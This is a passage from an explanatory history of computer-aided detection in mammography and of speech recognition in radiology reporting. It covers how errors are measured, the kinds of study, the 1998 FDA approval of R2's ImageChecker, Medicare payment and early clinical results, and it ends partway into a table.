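# Computer-aided detection and speech recognition in radiology: what decades of use showed about error, reliance and safety

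## How a scan becomes a report, and how errors are counted

Radiology uses images such as X-rays, CT scans, MRI and ultrasound to find and follow disease. A radiologist is a doctor who specialises in reading these images and reports the findings in writing, usually to another doctor. Two kinds of software entered this work long before current AI. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks places on an image for the radiologist to look at again, came into American mammography (X-ray examination of the breast) in 1998. Speech recognition, which turns the radiologist's dictation into text, was first used in radiology in 1981. Deep-learning detection software and language models have since come into use for the same two tasks.

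Researchers have studied the older tools, computer-aided detection and speech recognition, for decades. To follow their findings, readers need to know how a report is produced and how researchers count errors, because part of the disagreement about these tools is about how to count.

### From image to signed report

A 55-year-old woman with no symptoms comes for a screening mammogram. A technologist compresses each breast and takes X-rays, usually from two angles. Older machines recorded the images on film. Digital machines store them as files, which a radiologist can open in the same building or far away (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, 2009). The radiologist looks for masses, distortions of the tissue and microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium that sometimes accompany early cancer. The radiologist also compares the images with any earlier ones.

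At this point, CAD software searches the same image for patterns that resemble cancer and marks them with prompts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires the radiologist to read the image before looking at the prompts, and the radiologist must not disregard a finding because the software didn't mark it. This is called second-reader use. The radiologist then has to sort the prompts, most of which are false. In one study that Nover and colleagues cite, radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

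The radiologist then either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Often these are only extra images, but some women go on to have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small tissue sample for laboratory testing.

Speech recognition is used when the radiologist dictates the report. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, describe two ways of using it. On the "back-end" route, the software converts a recording to text, a transcriptionist (a person trained to type or correct medical dictation) edits it, and the doctor reviews and signs it. On the "front-end" route, the doctor dictates straight into the record and corrects the text without a transcriptionist, which is called self-editing. As a result, according to Brady (2016) in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, radiologists now have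 to do their own proofreading, which many of them used to leave to transcriptionists.

Once the radiologist signs the report, it becomes part of the patient's permanent record. The referring doctor may phone to discuss the case, but according to Brady, in the vast majority of cases the report is the radiologist's only chance to convey what the images show. A correct reading is of little use to the patient if it is worded wrongly in the report that the doctor uses to decide what to do next.

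### Seeing, judging and reporting

A report can fail in three ways. The radiologist may miss the abnormality, notice it but misjudge what it means, or judge it correctly but communicate it badly. Brady attributes 60–80% of interpretive errors to missed abnormalities and 20–40% to misjudgment.

Errors of seeing and errors of judgment are harder to separate than those percentages suggest. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment in which Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist's gaze never came near the nodule, a recognition error if it rested near the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it rested there longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors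 and 45% were decision errors, so the radiologists had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed.

This matters for CAD because its prompts direct attention to a place. A prompt is the obvious remedy for a lesion that nobody looked at, but it is less certain to help when the radiologist has already looked at the lesion and passed over it, since they may do so again.

Other misses happen when the radiologist finds one abnormality and stops looking for more, which is called "satisfaction of search". Brady reports a classification of 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre, in which satisfaction of search accounted for 22% and plain failure to report a visible abnormality for 42%. Only 0.08% were correct reports that never reached the referring doctor. The scheme had no category for badly written reports, so the data can't be used to estimate how often poor wording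 misleads.

The overall error rate depends heavily on which studies are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% for films that contain an abnormality and about 4% for the mixture of normal and abnormal studies in an ordinary practice. The second rate is lower because most studies in ordinary practice are normal and contain no abnormality to miss.

### Two readers or one

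Double reading is an old safeguard against misses. Two radiologists read each screening image, and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers plus an arbiter as the European standard and single reading as the norm in the United States.

The effect of a second reader depends on how the programme handles disagreement. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* summarises European studies in which double reading found more cancers than single reading. Recall rose when there was no consensus or arbitration step and fell when there was one. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes an analysis of the English programme, where double reading found more cancers and led to fewer recalls than a hypothetical single reading. The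 cancers that only the second reader found tended to be smaller and of lower grade. Finding them could mean earlier treatment or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman.

In the United States, CAD had to improve on the performance of a radiologist working alone. In Europe, the interesting question was whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers, which was a much harder comparison.

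### Counting when the disease is rare

Nearly every study of detection uses four measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened who is called back for more tests, and the positive predictive value is the share of those recalled who turn out to have cancer.

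Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and 50 of them have breast cancer. With a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 90%, the result is this:

| | Cancer | No cancer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 43 | 995 | 1,038 |
| Not recalled | 7 | 8,955 | 8,962 |
| All | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The radiologists find 43 cancers and miss 7. They also recall 10% of the 9,950 healthy women, which is 995 women. In total they recall 1,038 women, a recall rate of 10.4%. Of those, 43 have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 4%.

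These invented figures are close to real ones. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (2017), which covers 1.68 million American screens from 2007 to 2013, reports a sensitivity of 86.9%, a specificity of 88.9% and a positive predictive value of 4.4%. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) compares ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, a newer technique that images the breast in layers. On 1.84 million ordinary digital mammograms from 2011 to 2018, radiologists found 9,822 cancers, missed 1,390 and raised 179,730 false alarms, about 18 for every cancer found.

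Because cancer is rare, a small drop in specificity causes many false alarms. In the worked example, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to half a cancer, while one point of specificity corresponds to about 100 healthy women. A tool that raised sensitivity from 86% to 90% and lowered specificity from 90% to 88% would therefore find two more cancers and cause 199 more false alarms. Nobody can judge from the percentages alone whether that is worthwhile. The judgement requires these counts, and it also depends on values, since a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall are very different harms. *Monitoring and evaluation of breast cancer screening programmes* points out that cancers are a minority of recalls, so programmes use the recall rate as a quick gauge of false alarms.

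Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how cautious the reader is. A radiologist who recalls patients at the slightest doubt will have high sensitivity and low specificity, and a stricter colleague will have the reverse, even if the two are equally skilled. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates skill from strictness. The reader, or the software, grades every case for suspicion. The researcher then moves the cut-off for recall from strict to lax and plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) at each step. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, and equals the chance that a random case with cancer gets a higher grade than a random case without. *Computer-aided assessment of diagnostic images for epidemiological research* notes that the main requirement is knowing the true disease status. The area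 is of limited practical use because it includes cut-offs that no clinic would use, while patients are affected by the one their clinic does use.

A missed cancer only comes to light later, so counting misses requires a follow-up period. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Onega and colleagues count cancers for 12 months after the screen, while *Flemish breast cancer screening programme* counts interval cancers for 24 months. Longer follow-up finds more of them, which lowers the measured sensitivity even if the radiologists are equally good. *Breast cancer survivors' risk of interval cancers and false positive results* reports lower sensitivity than two American studies and attributes the difference to their 12-month limit.

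Not every interval cancer reflects a mistake. *Retrospective observation on contribution and limitations of screening for breast cancer* reports that, of 240 interval cancers in Korea, 78 had left no sign on the earlier mammogram, 78 had left minimal signs, and reviewers classed 84 as missed. Hindsight can bias such reviews. Brady cites a study of earlier mammograms from women in whom mammography later revealed cancer. Reviewers who did not know the outcome saw evidence of cancer in 41% of these mammograms, while those who knew saw it in 75%.

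### Errors in the text

Speech recognition errors are measured differently. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the doctor spoke. The report error rate is the share of reports with at least one error. Both appear in the literature as "the error rate", but they can differ by a factor of a hundred. Zhou and colleagues studied signed surgical, office and discharge notes, not radiology reports, and found 0.3 errors per 100 words, yet 42.4% of the notes contained an error.

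No fixed formula converts one figure into the other, because the result depends on how long the reports are and how the errors cluster. If one word in 100 is wrong and the errors fall at random, about 39% of 50-word reports will contain an error, and about 87% of 200-word reports. The notes in that study averaged about 500 words, so the same number of errors scattered at random would have affected nearly four in five notes, almost twice the share that the researchers found. One study may therefore report 99% accuracy and another may report errors in a third of reports, even if both tested the same software. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (Johnson, Lapkin and colleagues, 2014) described the results of its 14 studies one by one because the measures varied too much to pool.

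Neither rate shows how much an error matters. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the software inserted the word "no" into a dictated sentence reporting a bile duct obstruction. Both rates count this the same as a stray "the". Many studies therefore also count clinically significant errors, meaning those that could change how someone understands the report or treats the patient, though studies differ on which errors qualify.

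### The kinds of study

The evidence on both tools comes from a few study designs, and the same tool can look good in one and poor in another.

A reader study is an experiment in which radiologists read a prepared set of cases whose outcomes the researchers already know. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* notes that such studies let researchers try many ways of using CAD without affecting anyone's care. But the mixture of cases is artificial. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 mammograms, of which 31 came from women who developed cancer within two years. A reader with the sensitivity and specificity from the worked example would have a positive predictive value of about 75% on such a set, compared with 4% in the clinic. Radiologists may also read differently when they expect cancer in one case in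 four rather than one in 200.

Many reader studies of CAD use sequential reading, in which the radiologist records a verdict on a case unaided, then looks at the prompts and records another. FDA guidance from 2012 accepts this for second-reader software, as *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* explains. For software that shows its marks from the start, the guidance recommends two separate readings at least four weeks apart, one with the software and one without. Sequential reading needs only one session per case, and each radiologist serves as his or her own comparison. But radiologists give the unaided verdict knowing that they will see the prompts seconds later. And where the rules allow them only to add findings, the second verdict cannot contain fewer cancers than the first, so the design cannot detect cancers that radiologists overlook because they rely on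 the prompts. Earlier comparisons found that sequential and separate readings gave similar results; *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* found a larger difference, though with software that advises on diagnosis instead of detection.

Before-and-after comparisons use figures from real clinics, recorded before and after a department bought a tool. Their weakness is that other things change too. Onega and colleagues found that the recall rate for digital mammography fell from 11.6% in the 2007–2013 benchmarks to 10.3% in the 2011–2018 benchmarks, with no change in the type of imaging. A clinic that had bought new software during those years might well have credited it with the drop.

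The choice of outcome can also mislead. In AuntMinnie's *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, objected to judging the software by the number of cancers found. He argued that the best users could hope for was to find cancers at an earlier stage. A cancer found this year will not be there to find next year, so a useful tool may leave the yearly count about the same.

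A registry cohort links the examinations of very large numbers of ordinary patients to records of later cancers. Researchers can therefore count missed cancers, which they cannot do with a database that lacks this link. The weakness is selection bias, because patients are not randomly assigned to a technology. In the registries that Onega and colleagues used, 21.1% of tomosynthesis examinations were of women with a family history of breast cancer, compared with 16.9% of digital mammograms. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the registry recorded.

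Randomised trials deal with selection by assigning each woman's images to a reading method at random. They are slow and expensive, and even large ones are imprecise when the disease is rare. In a trial that Gilbert and colleagues published in 2008, readers examined the images of 28,204 women both by double reading and by single reading with CAD. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* reports that the confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity still extended about seven percentage points in either direction, and it criticises the trial for incomplete follow-up. All the readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 cases a year, so the result may not apply to less experienced readers.

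## Building detection software and winning approval, 1960s to 1998

In 1963 Gwilym Lodwick, a chest radiologist from Iowa, published a system for predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient with lung cancer would still be alive a year later. Lodwick scored each X-ray himself on a long list of features, such as the size of the tumour and the sharpness of its edge, and the computer worked only from his scores. *Fifty years of computer analysis in chest imaging* credits him with introducing the term "computer-aided diagnosis" to the scientific literature in 1966.

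### From replacing radiologists to assisting them

Despite Lodwick's term, researchers in the 1960s generally assumed that computers would replace radiologists in finding abnormalities. Doi (2007), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging*, blames the failure of their attempts partly on weak computers and a shortage of digital images, but he thinks the more serious mistake was expecting too much. Other fields of medicine had the same experience. R. L. Engle, looking back on 30 years of such work in haematology, concluded that "we should stop trying to make computers act like diagnosticians".

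In the early 1980s, Kunio Doi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago took up the problem again with a smaller aim. Hospitals were beginning to plan digital archives for their images, but the group doubted that storage alone would do much for radiologists, so it looked for ways a computer could help them read the images. Success looked uncertain, so the group picked diseases where it would matter most. Maryellen Giger worked on lung nodules, Heang-Ping Chan on clustered microcalcifications in the breast, and others on blood vessels. Some computer scientists told them it wouldn't work.

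The smaller aim lowered the standard the software had to meet. A computer that reads alone must match a radiologist's sensitivity and raise very few false alarms. Doi points out that with even one false alarm per case, a radiologist would have to check every case, and the reading would no longer be automatic. A computer that assists can be much less accurate than the radiologist and still help, if it catches some of what the radiologist misses and its false alarms are easy to dismiss. Researchers therefore couldn't judge the software by how well it performed on its own, and had to test radiologists with and without it.

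The Chicago group published the first such experiment on microcalcifications in 1990. Its software found 87% of the clusters but put an average of four false prompts on each image, and Doi recalls that the group had no idea whether anyone could use such output. Chan and her co-workers had radiologists look for clusters under conditions that imitated the rapid reading of screening mammograms. The prompts significantly improved the radiologists' accuracy, as measured by ROC curves. When the researchers simulated a program with only one false prompt per image, accuracy rose further, but the extra gain could have been due to chance.

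This result showed that radiologists could work with software much less accurate than themselves, but it came from a laboratory and covered only one kind of abnormality. It left unknown how radiologists would treat prompts in a clinic where almost nobody has cancer. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, note that until about 1998 most evaluations tested the software without a radiologist.

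The Chicago group had meant from the start to get its work into hospitals, and it filed its first patent in 1987. By 1993 its microcalcification software found 87% of clusters with one false prompt per image, and the group licensed it to a company that year. *Opportunities and challenges of computer aided diagnosis in new millennium* names R2 Technology as the manufacturer of the commercial device that came out of the Chicago research. Also in 1993, the group set up a film scanner at the main American radiology conference and invited 118 breast radiologists to bring their own cases. Doi calls the results of this informal test promising. By about 1994 a prototype at Chicago was running on screening mammograms and printing its prompts on thermal paper.

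### How the software found a cluster

*Anniversary Paper* (Giger, Chan and Boone, 2008) describes a sequence common to most detection programs of the 1990s. Mammograms were still on film, so a scanner first had to digitize them. R2's ImageChecker M1000 used a laser to turn each film into a grid of about 6,000 by 6,000 grey values, according to *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging. The software then traced the outline of the breast so that it could ignore everything outside it.

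The next step was to filter the image. A microcalcification is a small bright speck, but dense breast tissue is bright too, so the software can't just pick out the brightest points. Suppose fatty tissue has a brightness of 100, dense tissue has 160, and a speck adds 30 to the brightness of the surrounding tissue. A cut-off of 140 would flag all the dense tissue but miss a speck in fatty tissue, because the speck's brightness would be only 130.

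The Chicago group's solution was to filter the image twice and subtract one result from the other. Chan, Doi and colleagues (1987), in *Digital Mammography*, described an early version. One filter brings out objects the size of a speck, while the other smooths them away and leaves the background. In the example, the first filter gives 130 for the speck in fatty tissue and the second gives 100, a difference of 30. For a speck in dense tissue, the values are 190 and 160, again a difference of 30. Where there is no speck, the difference is close to zero. Real filters give less exact results, but after subtraction a single cut-off can find candidate specks in most parts of the breast.

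Many of these candidates are noise or normal tissue, so the software measures each one. Researchers chose the measurements by hand, guided by what they knew of how radiologists read images. They included the size, shape and contrast of the speck, and similar features of the group it belongs to. Each candidate becomes a row of numbers, much like one of Lodwick's patients, except that the computer now does the scoring. Software in the 1990s could use only the features researchers had thought of, while later deep-learning programs learned from examples which features to measure.

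A classifier then turns the measurements into one score for suspicion. It may be a set of rules, such as discarding any speck above a certain size, or a small neural network, or a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the measurements, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the developers set by training the classifier on cases with known outcomes. R2 had only several hundred such cases, a mixture of cancers and normal mammograms. The specks that matter tend to occur in clusters, so the ImageChecker counted a group as a finding only if it had at least three bright spots above its threshold.

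Finally, the software places a prompt on every candidate whose score passes a threshold. The M1000 took about six minutes to process the four images of a standard screening examination. The manual from Hologic (2008), the product's later owner, describes a version that marks calcifications with a triangle and a mass with an asterisk.

### Masses and the choice of threshold

Masses were harder to find than microcalcifications. A mass is a patch of denser tissue among other dense tissue, so it contrasts less with its surroundings. Masses also vary far more in appearance. Some have smooth borders and others have lines radiating from them, and overlapping normal tissue in the image can imitate or hide either kind. Early programs compared the left breast with the right and treated a difference as suspicious, as CancerNetwork's *CAD helps radiologists ID small breast cancers* explains. Later programs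 searched for dense regions whose brightness changed in a typical way at the edge, or for centres of radiating lines. The remaining steps were the same as for calcifications but used different features.

A 2001 study by Birdwell and colleagues, reported by Muralidhar and colleagues, tested an early version of the ImageChecker on cancers that radiologists had missed. The software marked 30 of 35 calcifications (86%) and 58 of 80 masses (73%). R2's own figures for its next version were 98% for calcifications and 86% for masses, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*. Masses made up 70% of the missed cancers in Birdwell's study, so the software was weaker on the kind of lesion that radiologists missed more often.

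Hologic warned that dense tissue, which hides cancers from radiologists, lowers the software's sensitivity too. Software that misses the same cancers as radiologists helps them less than its sensitivity would suggest. The software also could not compare a mammogram with earlier ones, as radiologists routinely do, and it was less sensitive to masses larger than 2.5 cm.

The developers could always catch more cancers by lowering the threshold, but this also produced more false prompts. In an invented example, software with a strict threshold might mark five of ten cancers that radiologists had overlooked and place one false prompt on each examination, while with a lax threshold it might mark eight and place three. This trade-off is unavoidable for any given classifier, and only a better classifier can improve both numbers. That happened between 1993, when the Chicago software found 87% of clusters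 with one false prompt per image, and 2007, when Doi estimated that the latest commercial product found 98% with 0.25 false prompts per image.

Developers of second-reader software have a reason to choose a lax threshold, because a cancer that gets no prompt may go undetected, whereas a false prompt does not harm the patient if the radiologist dismisses it. R2 later let clinics choose among several settings, so the same product could have a different sensitivity and produce a different number of prompts at two hospitals.

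### Reading first, prompts second

The FDA (1998) described the intended routine when it announced the approval of the ImageChecker. The radiologist reviewed the films in the conventional way, then activated the device and looked at the highlighted areas on a monitor. The radiologist then re-examined those areas on the original film and decided whether any needed follow-up. The monitor was used only to show where to look, because the digitised copy was not good enough for a diagnosis.

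The approval specified this sequence. The statement in FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record limits the device to marking regions "after the initial reading has been completed", to reduce "observational oversights". Hologic's manual describes the device as an aid to detection, not interpretation, and includes the rule against dropping findings the device did not mark.

The restriction made the device much easier to defend. If radiologists follow it, they still report every cancer they find unaided, however poor the software is, and the main risk is that prompts lead to unnecessary recalls. R2 therefore had to show only that its software marked some of the cancers that radiologists overlook, without too many false prompts. The software could not read a mammogram, and R2 did not have to show that it could.

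This argument depends on what the radiologist does. A hurried reader could glance at the films, activate the prompts and concentrate on those, and a doubtful finding might seem less worrying if the software had not marked it. The device could not check how thoroughly anyone had looked beforehand.

### The evidence for approval

The FDA received R2's application on 16 December 1997 and approved the device on 26 June 1998, a little over six months later. R2 had to obtain premarket approval. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA hears debate digital mammo status*, this route requires original clinical research on safety and efficacy and often took several years. The alternative, 510(k) clearance, usually took a few months and required the maker to show that a device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

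An advisory panel unanimously endorsed the ImageChecker. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* quotes FDA medical officer William Sacks, who told the panel that the device could mark 31–44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists were then identifying.

In its announcement, the FDA cited clinical studies by the manufacturer that covered more than 40,000 mammograms. It reported that the device raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. Of the 20 cancers that radiologists missed, it said, about half had suspicious features that they had overlooked, and the other half had features that looked benign. The software would probably help mainly with the overlooked ten. Assuming that it caught almost four in five of these would give the reported increase of almost eight.

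*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, published by Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues in 2000, contains the best-known evidence from this period. As Nover and colleagues summarise it, radiologists had a miss rate of 21%, and CAD could have reduced it by 77%. Taken literally, this would raise detection from 79 of every 100 cancers to about 95, twice the improvement that the FDA had announced. The two estimates probably differ because they count different misses as avoidable.

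The 77% comes from a retrospective design that other researchers also used. Researchers retrieve earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer, select those that radiologists had cleared although the cancer was already visible, and count how often the software marks the cancer. CancerNetwork's *CAD system boosts early detection breast cancer* describes one example, by Destounis and colleagues. Of 519 women with cancer, 318 had an earlier mammogram, and the researchers judged that 52 of these women should have been recalled at the time. The software marked 71% of these misses, or about 37. *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003) applied the same approach to 177 missed cancers.

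This design is a reasonable test of whether the software can mark cancers that people miss, but it doesn't show whether radiologists would have found those cancers with its help. In the clinic, the correct prompt would have appeared among false ones, and the radiologist would have had to pick it out without knowing the outcome. The radiologist might also have already looked at the lesion and rejected it, as happened with many of the missed nodules in the eye-tracking experiment. The 77% is therefore better understood as an upper limit, reached only if radiologists acted on every correct prompt.

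The design also leaves out most of what happens in screening. The 52 misses in the Destounis study came from a clinic that had screened 64,442 patients that year. A set of only missed cancers can't show how many healthy women would have been recalled because of a false prompt. It also excludes the cancers that radiologists did find, so it can't show whether they might have dismissed some of those because the software didn't mark them. And hindsight can bias the reviewers who decide which cancers were visible.

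The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) announced the 71% result under a headline that left out such caveats, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004). The text below it made the weaker claim that specialists using CAD "had the potential to identify" the missed cancers. In that part of the work, no radiologist had detected anything with the software.

According to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a database entry on the device, the FDA approved the protocol for a post-approval study in February 1999. R2 was already free to sell the product by then.

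### One extra cancer, thousands of false prompts

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement with CAD in a large American cohort. They also calculated what radiologists could expect if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate. Radiologists who found four or five cancers per 1,000 women would then find five or six, but to find the additional cancer they would have to review and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false prompts.

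Figures from researchers who favoured CAD lead to much the same total. Doi's estimate for calcifications was 0.25 false prompts per image, and Muralidhar and colleagues give 0.40 to 0.74 per image for masses. With four images per woman, the result is this:

| | False prompts per image | Per woman | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Masses | 0.40–0.74 | 1.6–3.0 | 1,600–2,960 |
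| Together | 0.65–0.99 | 2.6–4.0 | 2,600–3,960 |

Defenders of CAD argued that an average of two to four false prompts per woman was manageable. Muralidhar and colleagues hold that radiologists quickly recognise most false prompts and dismiss them with no harm to the patient. This is plausible for most of them, which fall on things such as harmless calcifications that any specialist would know at a glance.

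If a radiologist spent five seconds on each false prompt, finding the extra cancer would take three to six hours of attention. If the radiologist wrongly acted on 1% of the false prompts, each in a different woman, they would recall 20 to 40 more healthy women per 1,000. In a clinic that already recalled 100 women per 1,000, recalls would rise by 20–40%.

The one useful prompt is also unlikely to be easy to judge, because it marks a cancer that the radiologist has just failed to report. A radiologist who reads 1,000 screening mammograms a year would see such a prompt about once a year, after learning from thousands of others that the software is nearly always wrong. Later versions of the ImageChecker could draw higher-ranked prompts larger, but this helps only if the software gives high ranks to the cancers that people miss.

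## Payment, rapid adoption and the first results from practice, 1998 to 2008

The ImageChecker spread slowly at first. Within three years of its approval, 10% of American mammography facilities were using CAD, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), and Lehman and colleagues estimated that it was used on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, which had since begun to pay extra for it. Most of the results from ordinary clinics came while use was already growing.

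### An extra $19.13

In 2000, Congress required Medicare to cover CAD, according to Health Imaging's *AIM: Medicare coverage fuels mammo CAD usage*. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Medicare approved payment in 2001, and Lehman and colleagues report that it increased payment in 2002, so these dates probably mark successive steps.

In 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 for CAD on a film mammogram, on top of a basic fee of $85.65, as Nafziger reported in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (2010). CAD therefore raised the payment per examination by 22%. A system was priced at $50,000 to $175,000 around 2005, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so a clinic needed between 2,600 and 9,100 Medicare mammograms to earn back the price. Joshua Fenton, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Davis, estimated about 5,000 and told Nafziger that everything after that was "money in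 the bank". A clinic without the capital could send its films to an outside service, and at least one charged less per examination than Medicare paid. CAD also added labor costs, since staff had to feed each film into a scanner and radiologists had to spend time on the prompts.

Fenton and his colleagues examined the politics of the payment in *Diffusion of Computer-Aided Mammography After Mandated Medicare Coverage* (2010). According to Health Imaging's summary, manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied Congress for it. Many women named breast cancer as a top health concern, and members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny them an advance in screening. Congress had also closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no body of its own to review medical evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*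 offers a different explanation, that low fees had led to a shortage of radiologists skilled in mammography and Medicare paid more for CAD to relieve it. The two accounts are compatible, because a shortage would have given the lobbyists a good argument.

The table shows how fast use then grew, combining estimates from samples of Medicare patients with national billing counts for 2004 and 2008. Health Imaging, NEJM Journal Watch and The ASCO Post's *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis* report the estimates, and *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) gives the billing counts.

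| Year | Medicare screening mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.5–4.8% |
| 2003 | 26.9% |
| 2004 | 39% |
| 2006 | 60.5% |
| 2008 | 74% |
| 2009 | 79.7% |

The timing suggests that the payment drove adoption, and CAD use in 2008 was higher in private offices (81%) than in hospitals (70%). But these are only correlations. Nafziger points out that greater awareness or better evidence could equally have persuaded radiologists, and one very favourable study appeared just as use began to climb.

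### Plano, 2001: the same mammogram read twice

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey published *Screening mammography with computer-aided detection* in September 2001. They screened 12,860 women over one year at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. The study was the largest clinical study of the technology at the time, according to CancerNetwork. They used sequential reading, recording one verdict before seeing the computer's prompts and another after.

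With the prompts, the number of cancers found rose by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. Freer told the RSNA meeting that no other new method had raised his centre's detection rate by 20% in one step.

Recall rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 154 women. The radiologists found 41 cancers before looking at the prompts and eight more afterwards. That is fewer than 20 additional recalls for each additional cancer, roughly the yield of ordinary American recalls, of which about one in 23 leads to a cancer diagnosis. CAD would have been well worth $19.13 if clinics everywhere could have repeated this result.

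However, in sequential reading, radiologists could add findings after seeing the prompts but not drop any, so some gain was almost certain. They may also have searched a little less thoroughly the first time because they knew prompts were coming.

A radiologist working without CAD might find 40 cancers among 10,000 women. In a sequential study, the same radiologist might find 38 before looking at the prompts and 42 afterwards. The measured gain would be four cancers, but the real gain over working without CAD would be two. If the final count were 40, the study would still show a gain of two cancers, or 5%, although the radiologist would have found just as many without CAD.

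Part of the gain could also come from the second look itself, because radiologists who return to an image after a prompt may notice things they missed the first time, whatever the software has marked. To separate the two effects, Freer and Ulissey would have needed a comparison in which radiologists looked again without prompts. The Plano centre also had many new patients. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reports that 27% of the women were having a baseline mammogram, and a first screen tends to reveal cancers that have built up over several years.

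The advantage of this design is that differences between patients or between readers cannot distort the result. Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, lists about a dozen such studies and trusts them more than comparisons of separate groups. Morton, Whaley and colleagues, in *Screening mammograms*, used the design on 21,349 examinations. *Diagnostic Imaging* summarized the studies available by about 2005 and put the initial rise in detection at 7% to 20%.

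### Pittsburgh, 2004: before and after

David Gur, a radiology researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, compared readings from the same practice with and without CAD. His group analysed 115,571 screening mammograms, about half of them read before the radiologists had the software, so reliance on its prompts could not have affected those readings.

The recall rate stayed at 11.4%, and the detection rate rose from 3.49 to 3.55 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could easily explain.

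Feig, Sickles and colleagues (2004) replied in a letter to the same journal. Michael Linver, who co-wrote the letter, told Diagnostic Imaging at about this time that low-volume readers were interpreting more of the country's mammograms and that CAD could help. Research from Norway and the United States had suggested that occasional readers gained most from the software.

Gur's figures are consistent with this argument. Among his seven busiest radiologists, the cancer detection rate fell slightly, from 3.61 to 3.49 per 1,000, and the recall rate fell from 11.6% to about 11%. Since both rates held steady across all 24 radiologists, both must have risen among the other 17. But a radiologist can also raise both rates by recalling women for less suspicious findings. A rise in both is therefore poor evidence that the software improved anyone's judgment, and the falls among the busiest readers could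 have been due to chance.

Gur, who described himself as a strong proponent of CAD, explained the flat detection rate much as Robert Nishikawa did. He said that CAD can only help radiologists find existing cancers sooner, so the yearly count should return to its old level. Tommy Cupples, a breast radiologist in South Carolina, saw a similar pattern in a two-year study of 27,000 women. Detection rose in the first year, but the gain wore off in the second. The increase over the whole period was not statistically significant, although the increase in invasive cancers of 1 cm or less was close to significant.

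A flat detection rate is therefore weak evidence against CAD and no evidence for it, because useless software would produce the same result. To distinguish useful software from useless software, researchers had to know which cancers the radiologists missed.

### Fenton's 43 facilities, 2007

Fenton and his colleagues could count missed cancers because they used registry data. Their study covered 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State from 1998 to 2002. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 2,351 of the women within a year of screening. Seven facilities started using the ImageChecker during the study, so the researchers could compare readings before and after the change at those seven, and readings with and without CAD across all 43.

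*NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) gives the main results. At the seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, the positive predictive value fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. Each of these changes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity rose from about 80% to 84%, but this increase could easily have been due to chance. Across all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

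A drop of three percentage points in specificity sounds small. For 10,000 women, of whom 50 have cancer, it works out like this:

| | Before CAD | With CAD | Change |
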